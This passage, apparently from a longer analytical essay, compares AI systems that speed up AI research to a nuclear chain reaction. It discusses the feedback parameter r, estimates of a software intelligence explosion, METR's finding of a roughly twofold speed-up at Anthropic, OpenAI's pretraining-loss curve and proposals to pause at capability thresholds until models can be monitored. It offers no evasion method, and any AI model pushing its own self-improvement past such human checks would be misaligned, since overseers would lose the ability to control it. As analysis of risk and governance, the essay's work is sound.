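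There are also good reasons to suspect bias. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own stock benefit if investors share their expectations. People who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to join an AI company. The staff may still be right, but their 1,334 answers are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

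Secret models probably don't explain most of the gap, because staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff who had far more capable unreleased systems in mind would probably have rated present abilities higher, unless they answered only about public models. The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would progress. Staff may judge that better because they watch new models in training, but Simon was as much an insider as anyone when he made his mistaken forecast in 1965.

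The scored forecasts give mixed evidence on whether knowing a subject well helps people forecast it. Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, perhaps because they followed AI closely. Virologists did worst on the laboratory experiment, possibly because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

An employee who sees an unreleased model can learn months before the public that AI has crossed a threshold. That is still less warning than Fermi's group got in 1942 from measuring k, the neutron multiplication factor. Anthropic's surveys could eventually test insider judgment directly, since insiders and outsiders answered the same question about the same year. But to score the answers in 2030, people will first have to agree on what counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

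## AI that speeds up AI research: the closest parallel to a chain reaction

AI companies now use AI to help build its successors. If a better system speeds up the research that produces the next one, each improvement helps cause another, much as each fission in a pile helps cause more.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

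AI that improves AI doesn't necessarily lead to runaway progress. A machine might design a slightly better one, which then makes a smaller improvement, and so on until progress nearly stops. Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile allows for this, because the reaction in a pile also dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the unknown quantity for AI the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and notes that it had received little attention.

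People now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet". Ord also uses it for cases in which people still do almost all the work. The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says the world is in the "early-to-middle stages" of it. Linch and Anthropic may agree about the facts and differ only in how they use the term.

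### What r measures

Recent models of the process depend on a number usually written r. Ord starts from a formula that economists often use:

rate of improvement = c × Aʳ

Here A is some measure of AI capability and c is a constant. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the rate rises faster than A does, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

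Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. This corresponds to an r of 2. The table compares this with two other values of r.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
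|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so on paper the computers become infinitely fast by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The formula would stop being accurate at some point, as Solomonoff's would once factories could not produce new chips any faster.

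Most recent models are about software, because better software can run on the chips a company already has. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, doubling A doubles the amount of AI research work that the same chips can do. The benefit is smaller in practice because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Ord writes r as 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate more work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Progress therefore speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β.

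Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought define r differently, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles, or λ/β in Ord's symbols. If software doubles more than once, the AI workforce has grown more than the work has become harder, and the next round goes faster. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they give different numbers elsewhere. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.1 by Ord's definition and 1.2 by Eth and Davidson's.

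### How large r might be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. A follow-up Davidson co-wrote, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The starting values of r in that model range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

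A range that wide is not much help here, because progress accelerates by itself at one end of the range for r and slows down at the other. American scientists' 1941 estimate of the critical mass, 2 to 100 kilograms, was also wide, but a bomb was practical at either end.

The two Forethought papers are also not independent estimates, because both draw heavily on 2024 work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu's team studied how software in fields such as computer chess and image recognition improved as human researchers put more effort into it. Nobody knows whether AI systems doing the research would get the same returns.

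### The shortage of computing power

Testing a new idea for training AI usually requires training models, which takes chips. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. The company might multiply its research workforce many times and still have most of it waiting for results.

Linch argues that the bomb would not have come in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. The history supports this, since the date of the Chicago reactor depended on deliveries of material and the bombs depended on huge factories.

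In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which research work and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If computing power stays the same, researchers in this model have to work four times as fast to find improvements twice as fast. AI that speeds up research work can therefore still speed up progress, but by much less.

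Eth and Davidson discuss this bottleneck and a related one, the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. They reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could keep shortening both. Ord accepts the mechanism but expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Such techniques, which writers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have discussed, are a problem for the Forethought argument because some of the past progress that looks like better software may have depended on companies using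 more computing power every year. That progress would not continue if computing power stayed fixed.

Davidson agrees that this weakens the case, but probably only a little. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the result much. The guess is reasonable, though companies keep most of these figures private.

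The objection is therefore strong if important discoveries require full-scale experiments, and much weaker if AI can make them with small, cheap ones. Neither side has shown which is closer to the truth.

### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

The first sign of a speed-up was the amount of code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. It added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

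METR made a more careful estimate, for which its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

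This was faster than some well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Under her assumption about computing power, that requires 4 to 9 times as much research work. She raises this to about 10 because ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this only weakly supports her figure because her estimate is very uncertain and people may misjudge their own productivity.

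Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

The public evidence has at least one other plausible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research, so nobody credited them with the speedup. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same change in training later.

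Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this account of the 2024 speed-up. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent training had not focused on that kind of task.

METR saw far more evidence than nostalgebraist did, and it already acknowledges that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace are secret. A one-off gain from a new training method should leave progress at a new, steady rate, whereas a loop with r above 1 should keep raising that rate. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's public scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the change, which fits a one-off gain, but a year of noisy data can't rule out a loop with r above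 1.

### OpenAI's loss record and the pace of adoption

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word).

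According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the early model GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47 percent, had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

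In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This does not show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with more computing power. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026 similarly. That explanation fits the sudden bend in the curve better than a feedback loop does, because a loop should speed up progress more gradually. It is less useful for predicting how long the fast pace will last.

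The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. Ord suspects so, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against the computation used in training. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from more chips.

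In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how quickly AI changes society will depend on people and organisations, which adapt slowly, rather than on the pace of research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

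That gap affects how to read METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on those tasks could double while AI remained much worse at deciding what is worth researching. The argument about slow adaptation is stronger for hospitals and schools than for AI companies, which can adopt a new model the day they finish it. A harmful ability might also do damage without institutions adopting it.

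### Why r is harder to use than k

Fermi's group measured k, the multiplication factor, in piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. Forecasters can't measure r in a similar small-scale test, because nobody has yet automated AI research completely. They have to infer it from the history of human research, and the range of their estimates includes both outcomes.

A twofold speed-up does not show that r is above 1 either. A pile with a k of 0.5, far below the threshold, still doubles the number of neutrons that an outside source supplies. Human researchers and new chips are the outside source for AI research today. AI can greatly increase the progress they produce even if it could not keep progress accelerating without them.

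The value of r also depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Because those ratings are logarithmic, the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years. Both descriptions are correct, but they would give different values of r. Nuclear chain reactions don't have this problem, because neutrons can be counted. Forethought avoids it by modelling efficiency, which has natural units, but this leaves out any gains in intelligence itself.

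Even a correct estimate of r might not stay correct. The difficulty of finding new ideas could rise faster as software approaches its limits, so r could fall from above 1 to below it. The value of k can also change, but Fermi's group had a theory to predict how and could check it by counting neutrons.

The two thresholds also behave differently. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but AI with an r below 1 would keep improving, with each doubling taking longer than the last. When k is steadily above 1, the number of neutrons grows by the same percentage in each generation, as AI would with an r of exactly 1. With r above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, at least until something limited growth.

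The effects of such a feedback loop could still be slow to show. Ord stresses the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. Audio feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away takes about a tenth of a second per loop, and a generation of neutrons in a reactor takes far less. Many of the loops in AI research may take months or years. Ord shows that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round.

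An r only slightly above 1 would be especially hard to notice. If r were 1.1 by Ord's definition, each doubling would take about 7 percent less time than the one before, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate could easily hide that difference. The pace of progress would double only after ten doublings.

Anthropic has already had trouble telling when it crossed a simpler threshold. Its policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thought it probably already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that models from 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold at the time, but agreed that the risk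 of catastrophe from them was low.

Some of the uncertainty comes from secrecy and could be reduced. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish how much their algorithms improve at different scales, which would help outsiders estimate r.
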